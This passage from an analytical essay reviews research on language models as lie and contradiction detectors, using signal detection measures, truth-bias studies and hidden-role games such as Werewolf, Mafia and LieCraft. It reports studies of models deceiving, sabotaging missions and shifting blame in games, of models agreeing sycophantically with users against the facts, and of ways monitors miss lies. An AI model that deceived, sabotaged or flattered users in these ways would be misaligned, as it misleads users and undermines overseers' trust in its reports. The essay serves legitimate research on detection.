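The left side counts the Spanish restaurants in the database, so $x$ must be 2, and the assistant's "three" breaks the rule. "Lebanese" breaks another rule, which requires later mentions of the requested food to match the request. There are six kinds of rule. The others require that each value is of the right type, that alternatives in a list differ, that the database has no matches when the assistant says there are none, and that it has at least one when the assistant says there are some. If the values in the dialogue are not among the solver's solutions, the dialogue is inconsistent. The nearest solution gives the smallest correction, which here changes "three" to "two", "Lebanese" to "Spanish" and "Beirut" to "Taberna".

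Labruna and colleagues tested the method on 108 pairs of dialogues and databases, half of which they had made inconsistent by changing values at random. Accuracy was 91.6% when the variables came from the dataset's own annotations and the solver checked the whole dialogue at once. It dropped to 79.0% when the solver checked each turn separately, so context mattered here too. When GPT-4o extracted the variables, accuracy was 75.9%. The tone of a sentence doesn't affect how the solver compares the values in it, but the solver depends on the language model to extract those values correctly.

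Even the 91.6% may be somewhat too high, because the researchers used the solver to help remove faulty dialogues from the data before the test. Someone also has to write the rules. A rule that a reported pressure must equal the logged pressure would catch the contractor's 3.1 bar. Catching the problem with the trip would take another rule, about where a person must be to inspect a pump.

### Contradictions that leave the tone unchanged

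If random changes make a dialogue read oddly, a judge could respond to the oddness without checking anything. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *RankJudge*. They had GPT-5.5 write pairs of conversations based on the same research papers or financial reports, with a single flaw in one turn of one conversation. One of the seven kinds of flaw is self-contradiction, in which the assistant contradicts its earlier correct claim by changing a qualifier or reframing the point. The flawed turn had to match the others in tone and length and could not contain phrases that announced the change.

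A judge received credit for a pair only if it identified the better conversation, the flawed turn and the kind of flaw. Judges and pairs each received a strength $\theta$, with the probability that judge $j$ is right about pair $q$ given by

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{\theta_j}{\theta_j+\theta_q}$$

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first of the 21 judges, and gpt-oss-20b ranked last. The fitted ratings put Gemini's odds of being right about any given pair at almost 1,000 times those of gpt-oss-20b. The weakest judges tended to blame "evasion" whatever the flaw was, while Gemini named each kind of flaw about as often as it occurred. So at least one model can often find a flaw that isn't obvious from the wording, which the simplest surface explanation would not predict. But the ranking covers all seven kinds of flaw, so it is only indirect evidence about contradictions.

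The set-up explanation doesn't easily account for one of the study's results. Claude Opus 4.7 was Anthropic's leading model at the time but ranked below Sonnet 4.6, so Tang and colleagues rewrote its prompt in four ways. They added hints about the categories, an explicit comparison of the candidates, decision rules, and an instruction to reason step by step. None of these raised it to the level of Sonnet 4.6 or the older Opus 4.6, and the researchers conclude that prompting can't close a gap in capability. But they also note that Opus 4.7 sets its own thinking time, whereas Opus 4.6 had a fixed budget. If that caused the difference, Opus 4.7 still fell short because it spent too little time reasoning, and the instruction to reason step by step didn't fix that.

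### Training a detector on inconsistency clues

*Unveiling Lies* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses dialogues in which people lied, or at least seemed to, whereas none of the contradictions discussed so far came from people trying to deceive anyone. One Chinese dataset, FinLIE, contains 832 conversations in which a payment company's customer service asks users about large transfers. In one conversation, the user first says the money is for a friend and then that it is for an online purchase. The other dataset, IDLIE, contains 720 interviews with students who answered questions about either a real identity, such as basketball fan, or one they had made up.

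Ji and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to write out the inconsistencies in a conversation and then give a verdict. They also marked turns that showed signs such as hesitation, refusal to answer or too much information.

| Detector | FinLIE accuracy | IDLIE accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with examples in the prompt | 68.1% | 50.0% |
| Llama 2, trained on verdicts only | 81.7% | 73.6% |
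| Llama 2, trained with the signs but no inconsistency clues | 83.2% | 73.1% |
| Llama 2, trained with the clues but no signs | 83.0% | 75.0% |
| Llama 2, trained with both | 85.6% | 75.6% |

Training made a large difference, but most of the gain came from the verdicts alone. Adding the inconsistency clues to the signs raised scores by 2.4 points on FinLIE and 2.5 on IDLIE. Each test set was a tenth of the data, so each gain amounts to about two conversations. The researchers call the improvement significant, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

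The clues are also questionable. ChatGPT wrote them after the researchers told it that the user was lying, which encourages it to report something suspicious whether or not there is a contradiction. In one published example, it cites a user's hesitant "ah, no" as a clue. The FinLIE labels have a related problem, because they record what two annotators believed after reading the conversation. If the annotators took inconsistency as a sign of lying, a detector that looks for inconsistency will match their labels even when the labels are wrong. IDLIE is the better test because the researchers knew which identities were false.

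ChatGPT's errors offer some support for explanations other than the set-up. It was given examples that spelled out the clues and was told to reason before answering, yet it often missed lies and wrote that it saw no obvious contradiction. Some of those conversations may not have contained a contradiction.

### Looking without being asked

In most of these tests, the model is told that something may be wrong, and at least half of the material contains a contradiction. A model monitoring ordinary messages has to detect rare contradictions among many messages that are fine, and a chatbot doing another task has to detect them without being asked.

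Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue*, tested the same 16 models with and without an instruction to check for conflicts. In their conversations, a user makes a request that conflicts with an earlier one without saying so. For example, one user asks for a family trip with children that avoids crowds, and then for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. The researchers first let the models respond normally and had another model check whether the reply mentioned the conflict. They then asked the models to classify the user's latest message as normal, an open revision or a hidden conflict.

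The 16 models detected an average of 19.8% of 60 hidden conflicts when responding normally and 25.0% when asked to classify the message. Asking for a classification increased the number of conflicts detected by 11 models and reduced it for the other five. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 17 conflicts to 24, but GPT-5.5 went from 18 to 7.

The small average gain suggests that models need more than an instruction. But these conflicts are matters of judgment, and a model could reasonably decide that parents on a family trip might still want a jazz show. Wang and colleagues found that after training on 2,487 examples, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, outperformed Opus 4.8 on their test. The researchers' standard for a conflict may therefore have been unclear to the larger models. GPT-5 did far better on Lewis and colleagues' dialogues, where the contradictions were much plainer.

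### Liars who keep their story straight

A check for contradictions can't catch a false story whose parts all agree. One student in the IDLIE interviews, who pretended to have a part-time job in market research, gave halting but consistent answers. Ji and colleagues' trained detector found no obvious contradiction and classified the student as honest, although human judges recognized the lie.

Finding no contradiction is only weak evidence of honesty. Suppose half of contractors lie, and 40% of the liars and 5% of the honest ones contradict themselves in a chat. A contractor whose chat contains no contradiction still has about a 39% chance of being a liar (0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95)).

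A procedure like VISTA could help a consistent liar, because it stores personal experiences from earlier turns and its second stage uses the store as evidence. If the model stores "I inspected all six pumps" as a personal experience in turn 1, it could label the claim verified when the contractor repeats it in turn 12. This matters less for VISTA's original purpose, where the claims mostly concern a document. A lie-detection monitor would have to keep what the speaker has said separate from what has been confirmed from the record.

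Comparing a contractor's report with a pressure log can expose invented readings, because the contractor doesn't write the log and may not know the numbers in it. But a contractor with access to the log could copy the logged 2.1 bar for pump 4 without going near the plant, and a detector that compares the two would label the reading as supported.

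## Failure to tell lies from truths, or reluctance to call anything a lie

A detector that misses most lies may be unable to separate them from truths. Or it may separate them fairly well but have such a high threshold for flagging a statement that most lies get through. The contractor's manager would see no alerts in either case. Lowering the threshold would help with the second problem, but with the first it would only add false accusations.

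Signal detection theory measures the two separately. It assumes that a detector assigns each statement some amount of suspicion and flags the statement if that amount exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity*, or d′, is the distance between the average lie and the average truth on this scale, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, or c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper about when language models should act, gives the standard formulas:

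$$d'=z(H)-z(F)\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H)+z(F)\,]$$

$H$ is the share of lies that the detector flags, and $F$ is the share of truths it flags. The function $z$ converts a share into the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left, so $z(0.5)$ is 0. A positive $c$ means that the detector is biased against flagging statements as lies.

| Detector | Lies flagged | Truths flagged | d′ | c | Balanced accuracy |
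|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 30% | 7% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 61.5% |
| Neutral | 68% | 32% | 0.94 | 0.00 | 68% |
| Blind | 30% | 30% | 0.00 | 0.52 | 50% |

For the reluctant detector, $z(0.30)$ is −0.52 and $z(0.07)$ is −1.48, so d′ is 0.95 and c is 1.00. It catches less than half as many lies as the neutral detector but separates lies from truths equally well, and moving its threshold to the midpoint would make the two almost identical. The blind detector catches as many lies as the reluctant one, but only because it flags 30% of all statements. The reluctant detector has a lower balanced accuracy than the neutral one, but AUROC would be about 0.75 for both.

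These formulas assume that levels of suspicion follow bell curves with the same spread for lies and truths, which we can't confirm from a single pair of rates. When a rate is close to 0% or 100%, one or two verdicts can change d′ considerably.

The four explanations for missed lies make different predictions. If detectors respond to how a statement reads, d′ should be near zero whenever liars write as well as honest people, and smoother writing should make truths and lies equally acceptable, which raises c. The plausibility explanation predicts the same for content that sounds likely, but d′ can be high when the lies are far-fetched. If the words contain no sign of a lie, prompts can change c, but only a record can raise d′. The set-up explanation predicts that d′ will rise once the model has the record, the instruction and room to reason. A prompt that makes a detector catch more lies therefore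 doesn't support the set-up explanation unless d′ also rises.

### Why trust is a reasonable default

None of the four explanations requires a detector to be reluctant to call something a lie. The best-known account of that reluctance comes from research on people. Levine (2014), in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, proposed that people are inclined to trust others and that this usually serves them well. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, explains that people normally believe a statement without considering whether it is honest, unless something prompts them to consider deception. Psychologists rely on this when a research assistant poses as another participant in an experiment. The real participants almost never suspect anything, so their accuracy at detecting this lie is close to zero, far below the 54% typical of experiments in which participants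 are asked to judge whether someone is lying.

People lean toward trust even when a request to judge honesty prompts them to consider that someone may be lying. Making them more suspicious helps them recognize lies but makes them worse at recognizing truths. Levine reports that the gains and losses roughly cancel out, so suspicion changes their bias toward answering "truth" or "lie" (c) but not their ability to tell the two apart (d′).

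Trust makes sense when lies are rare. If 50 of 1,000 messages are lies, a detector that flags nothing makes 50 mistakes. The neutral detector in the table would miss 16 lies and wrongly flag 304 honest messages, for 320 mistakes. The criterion with the lowest expected cost is

$$c^{*}=\frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{C_F}{C_M}\right)$$

where $p$ is the share of lies, $C_F$ is the cost of a false accusation and $C_M$ is the cost of a missed lie. With 5% lies, equal costs and a d′ of 0.95, the best c is about 3.1, and the detector should flag fewer than one lie in 200. If a missed lie costs 19 times as much as a false accusation, the best c is zero. A reluctant detector may therefore suit office small talk and be quite wrong for reports on cooling pumps. Levine also says that trust pays where most people are honest and being fooled does little harm.

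In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street compare this theory with the rival view that people make the best use of whatever information they have, through roughly Bayesian reasoning. On that view, people should become less trusting when they learn that half the statements are lies.

### How models compare with people

Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, collected nearly 1,000 judgments of whether statements were honest from people and language models. People called 59% to 64% of statements honest, depending on the prompt, while models called 67% to 99% honest. GPT-4 also failed to suspect deception when nobody asked about it.

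Those ranges are not enough to calculate d′, because they don't give separate rates for lies and truths. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* reprints both rates for the study's three models combined (GPT-3.5, Google's Bard, and GPT-4 through the ChatSonic service).

| What the prompt said | Lies flagged | Truths flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how likely deception was | 1.05% | 0.25% | 0.50 | 2.56 |
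| The text might be deceptive | 4.53% | 1.25% | 0.55 | 1.97 |
| Half the texts are deceptive | 44.67% | 22.00% | 0.64 | 0.45 |

The models caught about 40 times as many lies after learning the base rate, but d′, which measures how well they separate lies from truths, barely rose. It was never zero, so they had some of this ability even when they flagged almost nothing.

*Reasoning Isn't Enough* repeated the three prompts in 2025 with newer models and 200 hotel reviews. For most models it gives only accuracy $A$ and truth bias $T$ (the share of reviews called honest). Since exactly half of the reviews were fake, those two figures are enough:

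$$H=A-T+0.5\qquad F=1.5-A-T$$

The table averages the resulting rates over the three prompts.

| Developer | Model | Reasoning model | Lies flagged | Truths flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | Yes | 65% | 26% | 1.03 | 0.14 |
| | GPT-4.1 | No | 16% | 2% | 1.07 | 1.52 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 69% | 41% | 0.72 | −0.14 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | 42% | 24% | 0.49 | 0.45 |
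| DeepSeek | R1 | Yes | 28% | 15% | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| | V3 | No | 47% | 42% | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The paper suggests that reasoning lowers truth bias by making a model evaluate statements more analytically. The OpenAI pair doesn't support this. o3 caught four times as many fake reviews as GPT-4.1, but the two were about equally sensitive, and o3 was just more likely to flag a review, whether fake or honest. (GPT-4.1's sensitivity estimate, d′, is imprecise because the model flagged only six honest reviews in 300 verdicts.) In the DeepSeek pair, the reasoning model, R1, had the stronger truth bias. V3 flagged nearly half of all reviews and could hardly tell fake ones from real ones, while R1 flagged far fewer and was somewhat better at telling them apart. Reasoning may therefore have improved sensitivity in the DeepSeek and Anthropic pairs, but 200 reviews are too few to be confident about differences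 of this size.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to call reviews deceptive depended heavily on the prompt. It flagged 14% of honest reviews when asked the neutral question and about 61% when warned that the text might be deceptive. Step-by-step instructions also reversed Mistral-7B's bias on the DEFABEL texts, but its d′, a measure of how well it distinguished deceptive texts from honest ones, stayed near zero.

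The paper describes reasoning models as still more truth-biased than people, but the difference is small. The reasoning models called 59.3% of reviews honest on average, against 71.0% for the other models. Bond and DePaulo's human judges would have called 57% of statements honest in an equal mix of truths and lies, and the people in Markowitz and Hancock's study were at least as trusting as the reasoning models. Bond and DePaulo's averages imply a d′ of 0.20 for people. That is probably too low, because averaging over judges with different criteria reduces d′, and Levine puts the usual figure at about 0.4.

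Even so, a d′ of 1 on hotel reviews doesn't establish that o3 and GPT-4.1 are better lie detectors than people. Like the trained classifiers, the models may have distinguished between the two groups of people who wrote the genuine and fake reviews. They may also have seen the reviews during training.

### Whether models are trying to please

*Reasoning Isn't Enough* attributes part of the problem to *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. It points to GPT-4.1, o4-mini and R1, which recognized truths well and lies badly. But any detector that needs strong evidence before calling a statement a lie will show that pattern, whatever the reason for its high threshold. The user in this test had not written the reviews or expressed an opinion about them, so the model had no user opinion to agree with. For o4-mini, the paper's discussion mentions only the share of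 lies flagged, which rose from 7% to 32% when the prompt gave the base rate. That increase could mean that the model got better at telling lies from truths, or just that it called more statements lies.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes truth bias, or credulity by default, from sycophancy, or agreement with preferences that the user has stated. It found that reasoning models drifted toward agreement under pressure from users as much as other models did.

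Models do give way to users. Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, describes models that state a fact correctly when asked neutrally but reject it once the user expresses the opposite belief. In ten of the eleven small open models he tested, he traced the effect largely to a single weight matrix. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that models switched to the user's view more often when their own first answer had been wrong, and that written reasoning protected correct answers better than incorrect ones. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* gave models self-contradictory math problems. GPT-5.2, on a high reasoning setting, responded sycophantically to 36% of them, and to 70% once the researchers excluded problems beyond its ability.

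These results matter most when the speaker is also the user, as when a contractor reports directly to a chatbot, or when the user vouches for the speaker, as when a manager tells the monitor that the contractor is reliable. To show that sycophancy causes missed lies, researchers would have to present the same statements with and without the user's opinion and compare c and d′ across the two conditions.

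### Seven theories of lying as instructions

In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave 700 statements from five collections to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each prompt set out the principles of one of seven theories of deception, and in half of the runs the models also received passages from that theory's literature. Accuracy was 54.5% with the passages and 54.6% without them.

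Truth bias ranged from 32% to 88% depending on the theory, but accuracy ranged only from 51% to 59%. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gives the model a rule for deciding when it has little to go on, but no better information about the statement. Accuracy is a poor measure of this, however, because 59.4% of the statements were honest, so a detector that called every statement honest would have been more accurate than the model was with any of the seven theories.

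The published rates for each collection allow a better test. The table shows three of the theories, without the retrieved passages: truth-default theory, Paul Ekman's theory that liars leak emotion, and the theory that honest accounts contain more details and complications.

| Collection | Theory in the prompt | Lies flagged | Truths flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Truth-default | 3.5% | 0.25% | 1.00 | 2.31 |
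| | Leaked emotion | 30.0% | 4.0% | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| | Details and complications | 70.2% | 29.0% | 1.08 | 0.01 |
| Opinions about friends | Truth-default | 9.5% | 8.2% | 0.08 | 1.35 |
| | Leaked emotion | 36.8% | 31.0% | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| | Details and complications | 61.3% | 57.8% | 0.09 | −0.24 |

Within each collection, the theory changed the criterion a great deal but sensitivity very little. On hotel reviews, d′ was between 0.9 and 1.3 for all seven theories. Sensitivity depended instead on the material, as one would expect if only some lies leave traces in the wording.

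How readily the models called a statement a lie also depended on the material. With Ekman's theory in the prompt, they flagged 4% of honest hotel reviews but 75% of students who truthfully denied cheating in an interview, and 76% of those who had cheated. Truth bias is therefore not a fixed trait of a model. Velutharambath and colleagues likewise found that it varied more between datasets than between German and English.

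Philosophy bear's classifiers scored 74.8% on statements from the same Miami University database as the opinions about friends, equivalent to a d′ of about 1.3. The transcripts therefore contained signs of lying that the four prompted models failed to use, at least when their results are combined, and the models' low d′ on those opinions is not good evidence that the words carry no such signs. The main tables don't separate the models, so one can't calculate d′ for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate and most trusting of the four.

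### Adding a plausible explanation

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured how a plausible explanation affects judges that have a record to check. The 14 judges were multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Each judge saw an image, such as a chart or a medical scan, with a question and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers varied only the explanation that came with the answer. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the explanations and the answers, of which 96 were wrong and 84 were right.

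| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| A plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| The reasoning that produced the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The judges became more willing to accept both wrong and right answers. If we treat a wrong answer as the lie and a rejection as the flag, c rose by an average of 0.39 with a plain explanation and 0.45 with the reasoning. (Cai and colleagues define c with the opposite sign, so they report these as decreases.) With a plain explanation, the average d′ rose by only 0.04, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so a modest change in either direction remains possible. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

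Two judges were exceptions. Explanations hardly changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgments, and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones when given a plain explanation.

The surface and plausibility accounts both predict this kind of shift, but the study's controls suggest that smooth prose alone isn't enough to cause it. One control, a generic paragraph about "carefully examining the image", was the most predictable text of all by GPT-2's perplexity, yet it made the judges slightly less accepting. The other, an explanation written for a different question of the same type, was about as predictable as the real explanations, but it made all 14 judges more suspicious, and they rejected 54.0% of right answers. Persuasive rhetoric didn't matter either, since the techniques that used it most misled the judges no more than the others. An explanation had to support the particular answer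 to sway the judges, which points to plausibility or surface coherence rather than fluency.

Tu and colleagues also inserted irrelevant facts into a chain of reasoning, but the published figures for that test are not enough to calculate d′. The mismatched explanations in the multimodal study help interpret it. They raised d′ by just 0.05 on average, so the judges mostly became more suspicious without becoming more discerning. Tu and colleagues' main test does give enough figures to calculate d′. When Qwen3-8B saw the reasoning behind an answer, its d′ fell from about 1.0 to 0.7 while c rose from 0.5 to 1.4. The model became less discerning, but its readiness to object changed more.

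The judges were still using the images, since d′ fell in 40 of 44 comparisons when Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blanks. Lack of knowledge explained only some of their errors. On a set of easier questions, the judges gave the right answer themselves 93% of the time, but persuasive arguments still lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. The main test used each model's lowest reasoning setting, but asking the judges to reason first didn't remove the effect. Telling them to be conservative, or to work out their own answer before judging, helped on average but not with every model.

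The wrong answers in this study were mistakes, not attempts to deceive the judges. The result is also an average shift in c, which a monitor's operator could in principle correct by lowering the threshold. A detector with a d′ near zero would instead need better evidence or a better way of using it.

Better evidence can make a model much better at telling contradictory dialogues from consistent ones. In Lewis and colleagues' test, GPT-5 flagged 15% of the contradictory dialogues when it checked claims without access to the conversation. Its F1 score implies that it also flagged about 7% of the consistent ones, for a d′ of about 0.5. With access to the dialogue, the same procedure flagged 86% of the contradictory dialogues and 14% of the consistent ones, for a d′ of about 2.2. A lower threshold could not have achieved this, because at the original d′, a detector that caught 86% of the contradictions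 would also have flagged about 74% of the consistent dialogues.

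## What games of hidden roles show about live conversation

In the tests so far, most speakers made a statement and never had to defend it. In a live conversation, someone who suspects a lie can ask about it, and the liar can answer, accuse somebody else or change the subject. Researchers study this kind of exchange with social deduction games, in which some players hide their role and the others try to work out who they are by talking.

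The best-known hidden-role game is Mafia, which Dimitry Davidoff devised in 1986. Werewolf is the same game with a different theme. The mafia players, or werewolves, know who their partners are, while everyone else knows only their own role. At night the mafia secretly choose a player to kill. By day the survivors discuss who the mafia might be and vote to eliminate a suspect. The mafia win once they are as numerous as the other players, and the other players win if they eliminate all the mafia first. Many versions add special roles, such as a detective or seer who learns another player's role each night. These games suit research because some players have a strong reason to deceive, and researchers know every player's role and can run the same game hundreds of times.

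### Hidden roles and false statements

A player's role doesn't reveal which of their statements are false. Werewolves say many true things, and villagers sincerely accuse the wrong people. *Telling FIBS* (2026) sorts statements from the game Werewolf both by the speaker's role and by whether a model judge found a falsehood in them. It includes 1,673 statements from the werewolves' side in which the judge found none. To get an equal number of false statements from the villagers' side, the researchers replayed villagers' turns with an instruction to assert a specific falsehood.

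Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Read the Room?*, labeled 2,360 utterances from people playing a short version of Werewolf. They called an utterance true if it followed from what the speaker knew at that moment, false if it contradicted what the speaker knew, and neutral otherwise. Most utterances were neutral because they were guesses, opinions or questions. Lies were common in a few kinds of claim. For example, 51.6% of experienced players' declarations of their own role were false, compared with 18.9% of novices'.

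Roles also affect what players talk about. Cui and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell the wolves' side from ordinary villagers 88.1% of the time in Chinese Werewolf games between models. The same kind of classifier could tell the villagers' allies with special roles, such as the seer, from ordinary villagers 89.8% of the time. Both groups in the second comparison were on the same side, so the classifier must have picked up something other than deception, probably talk about inspections and other special abilities. A detector scored on how well it identifies roles could likewise do well without recognizing any lies.

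### Suspicion of honest players

In *WOLF*, Agarwal and colleagues used the speakers' own labels instead of roles. Each game had four villagers, two werewolves, a seer and a doctor, who protects one player each night. Players bid for the chance to speak, and each listener kept a running suspicion score for every other player. The newest rating made up 70% of that score and earlier ratings the other 30%, so an odd remark could still count against someone in later rounds.

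The paper reports an overall detection accuracy of 52%, but its counts imply 57%. The werewolves won 70 of the 100 games, the villagers' side won 10, and 20 ended without a winner.

Suspicion often fell on honest players who withheld information. Average suspicion was 53% for werewolves, 55% for the seer and 61% for the doctor. The seer has good reason to keep quiet, since the werewolves will want to kill anyone who can identify them. Suspicion of the seer averaged 57.2% before the seer revealed any findings and 48.5% afterwards. A monitor that treated reticence as a sign of lying would wrongly flag a contractor who can't discuss another client's business.

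The paper's abstract and body don't match, so it is hard to know how far to trust these figures. The abstract reports 7,320 statements, with deception in 31% of the werewolves' turns. The body reports 324 analyzed statements, 69.4% of which the speakers labeled deceptive, and werewolves gave that label to 56 of their 74 statements, or 76%. At the reported average of 32.4 statements per game, 324 statements would cover only ten games, and 100 games would have produced about 3,240. The speakers' labels add to the uncertainty. If a model labels its own caution deceptive, an observer who trusts the remark is counted as having missed a deception, even if the remark was true.

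The figures for different kinds of deception use yet another total, 710 statements. Agarwal and colleagues write that players caught fabrications more reliably than omissions, but their table shows the opposite. Players flagged 40.1% of fabrications, 57.5% of omissions and 51.4% of the statements that speakers called honest. At face value, fabrications aroused less suspicion than honest statements, which is close to what critics of these detectors complain about. However, the table includes only 28 fabrications.

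The paper also reports that suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% over a game while suspicion of villagers stayed level, which would mean that longer conversations help. But in its table of end-of-game suspicion, villagers were less suspicious of werewolves (46.0%) than of the seer (53.7%) or the doctor (51.7%).

### GPT-4o and human players

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared how well models and people deceive. They ran 35 games of Mafia in which GPT-4o controlled all ten players, two of them mafia, and took 28 games between people from an earlier dataset. GPT-4-Turbo then read the transcripts without the roles and named two suspects. It named at least one mafia player in 52.27% of the GPT-4o transcripts (37.77% for random guessing) and 58.62% of the human ones (40.29% for random guessing). It named both in 8.09% of the GPT-4o transcripts (2.20%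 for random guessing) and 12.64% of the human ones (2.64% for random guessing).

Kao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o deceives better than people do. The results by day show how little supports this.

| Transcript up to | GPT-4o games | Human games | Guessing among players not killed at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) | 38% |
| Day 2 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 16 of 28 (57%) | 42% |
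| Day 3 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 17 of 23 (74%) | 46% |
| Day 4 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (63%) | 52% |

The overall percentages count each game several times, because GPT-4-Turbo read it up to the end of day one, then day two, and so on. Even if all 198 transcripts were independent, the gap of about six percentage points would be smaller than its standard error of about seven. The gap reverses on day four, but this is also weak evidence because so few games lasted that long.

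The models' transcripts were also much longer, at about 29,500 words per game compared with 430 for people. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words, while people's averaged 6. GPT-4o's mafia players may have been harder to identify because they deceived well, or because the evidence against them was hard to find in a text almost 70 times as long. Kao and colleagues reject the second explanation because the detector improved as it read more days of the game.

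But some of that improvement would happen without any skill at reading the conversation. The mafia kill only bystanders at night, so every night death removes a candidate. With $k$ candidates left, two of them mafia, a random pair of names includes at least one mafia player with probability

$$1-\binom{k-2}{2}\Big/\binom{k}{2}$$

The last column of the table applies this to a ten-player game. The published chance level is calculated as if the detector might still name players who died at night. If the detector ruled them out, guessing would succeed in about 43% of the GPT-4o transcripts, not 38%.

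The study counts everything a mafia player says as a lie. But this version of Mafia has no special roles such as detective, so players have few facts to lie about beyond their own identity. GPT-4-Turbo's explanations rely mostly on behavior. In one published example, it flags Ronny as suspicious because several players voted against him, he took a "defensive stance" and he tried to direct suspicion elsewhere. Ronny was a bystander, and innocent people also defend themselves when accused. In another example, it flags Elliot partly because he accused and voted against River, who was mafia. Mafia players seldom vote against their partners, so this was stronger evidence of Elliot's innocence than of his guilt.

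GPT-4-Turbo did cite the record of who had voted for whom, but it interpreted the votes through general ideas of what is "typical of mafia behavior", which is closer to judging plausibility than to checking consistency. Neither explanation points to two claims by a suspect that contradict each other, though these are only two examples.

### Whether models deceive better than they detect

Agarwal and colleagues propose that models' ability to deceive is growing faster than their ability to detect deception. Their werewolves' 70 wins are weak evidence for this. If the group had eliminated a random survivor every day and the doctor had never saved anyone, the werewolves would have won 77% of the time. The study also doesn't compare older models with newer ones or small ones with large ones, so it can't measure how fast either ability is growing.

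*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models in more than 1,000 games set in places such as a hospital and an insurance company. At the start of each mission, five players secretly choose to cooperate or defect. Defectors try to sabotage the mission by playing harmful cards, and cooperators can accuse someone at the end. Models that were better at identifying defectors were generally better at sabotage too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most successful defector and Gemini 2.5 Flash the most accurate accuser, although Gemini chose to cooperate only 20% of the time and so had fewer chances to accuse anyone. The study scores the two skills on different scales, so it can't show which one models are better at.

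The defectors rarely needed to say anything false. Olson and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the successful deceptive speech, and outright falsehoods made up 9% of it for one DeepSeek model and 1% or less for each of the other 11 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied almost equally on influencing the group and shifting blame.

Some models are poor deceivers. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, Bauer (2026) had models play Secret Hitler, in which a hidden group of fascists tries to take over a government. Models such as Llama 3.1 70B often revealed information they were supposed to hide, and their games were about 40% shorter than games between people. Olson and colleagues found that models with 20 billion parameters or fewer struggled with *LieCraft*, and that some announced, "I AM A DEFECTOR!"

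*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduces Mafia to a single exchange. One villager dies in the night, and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The detective, the mafioso and the remaining villager then talk for two rounds and vote. The villager has no record to consult and must decide which of the other two to believe. In 14,000 games between ten models, the mafioso won only 35% of the time.

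Costa and Vicente describe the mafioso's chance of winning, $p$, with

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=v\,(m-d)$$

where $m$ is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, $d$ is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and $v$ is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. If $v$ is zero, the villager votes at random and nobody's skill matters. When they tested the formula on combinations of models that they had left out of the fitting, its squared error was 77% lower than that of a constant forecast of 50%. A successful lie in this game can therefore reflect an ineffective truth-teller as much as a talented liar or a gullible listener. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, never revealed that it was the detective in 69.9% of its games in that role.

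As villagers, Grok 3 Mini was right 85.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 50.6%, no better than chance. In one game Diana, the detective, announces that she has investigated Bob and that he is the mafioso. Bob calls this "suspiciously convenient". Alice, played by Claude Sonnet 4, says she is leaning toward believing Diana but then votes against her. Alice could have reasoned that if Diana was lying, the real detective had to be either Bob, who never claimed to be the detective, or the player who died in the night.

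Grok 3 Mini's score doesn't necessarily mean it could recognize lies. An accused mafioso almost always responded by accusing the detective, so a villager could do well just by trusting the first player who claimed to be the detective. That rule would stop working as soon as mafiosos learned to make the claim first.

### Games that leave a record

In Avalon, players leave a record that others can compare with what they say. Each round, a team of two or three goes on a quest, which any evil member can secretly sabotage. Everyone sees who was on the team, how each player voted on it and whether the quest failed. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, created 250 five-player games and tested detectors on 25 of them. Each detector played one good player and had to name the two evil players among the other four.

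| Detector | Games with both evil players named |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 25 |
| Qwen3-8B, best trained version | 18 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 of 25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 of 25 |
| Random guessing | About 4 of 25 |

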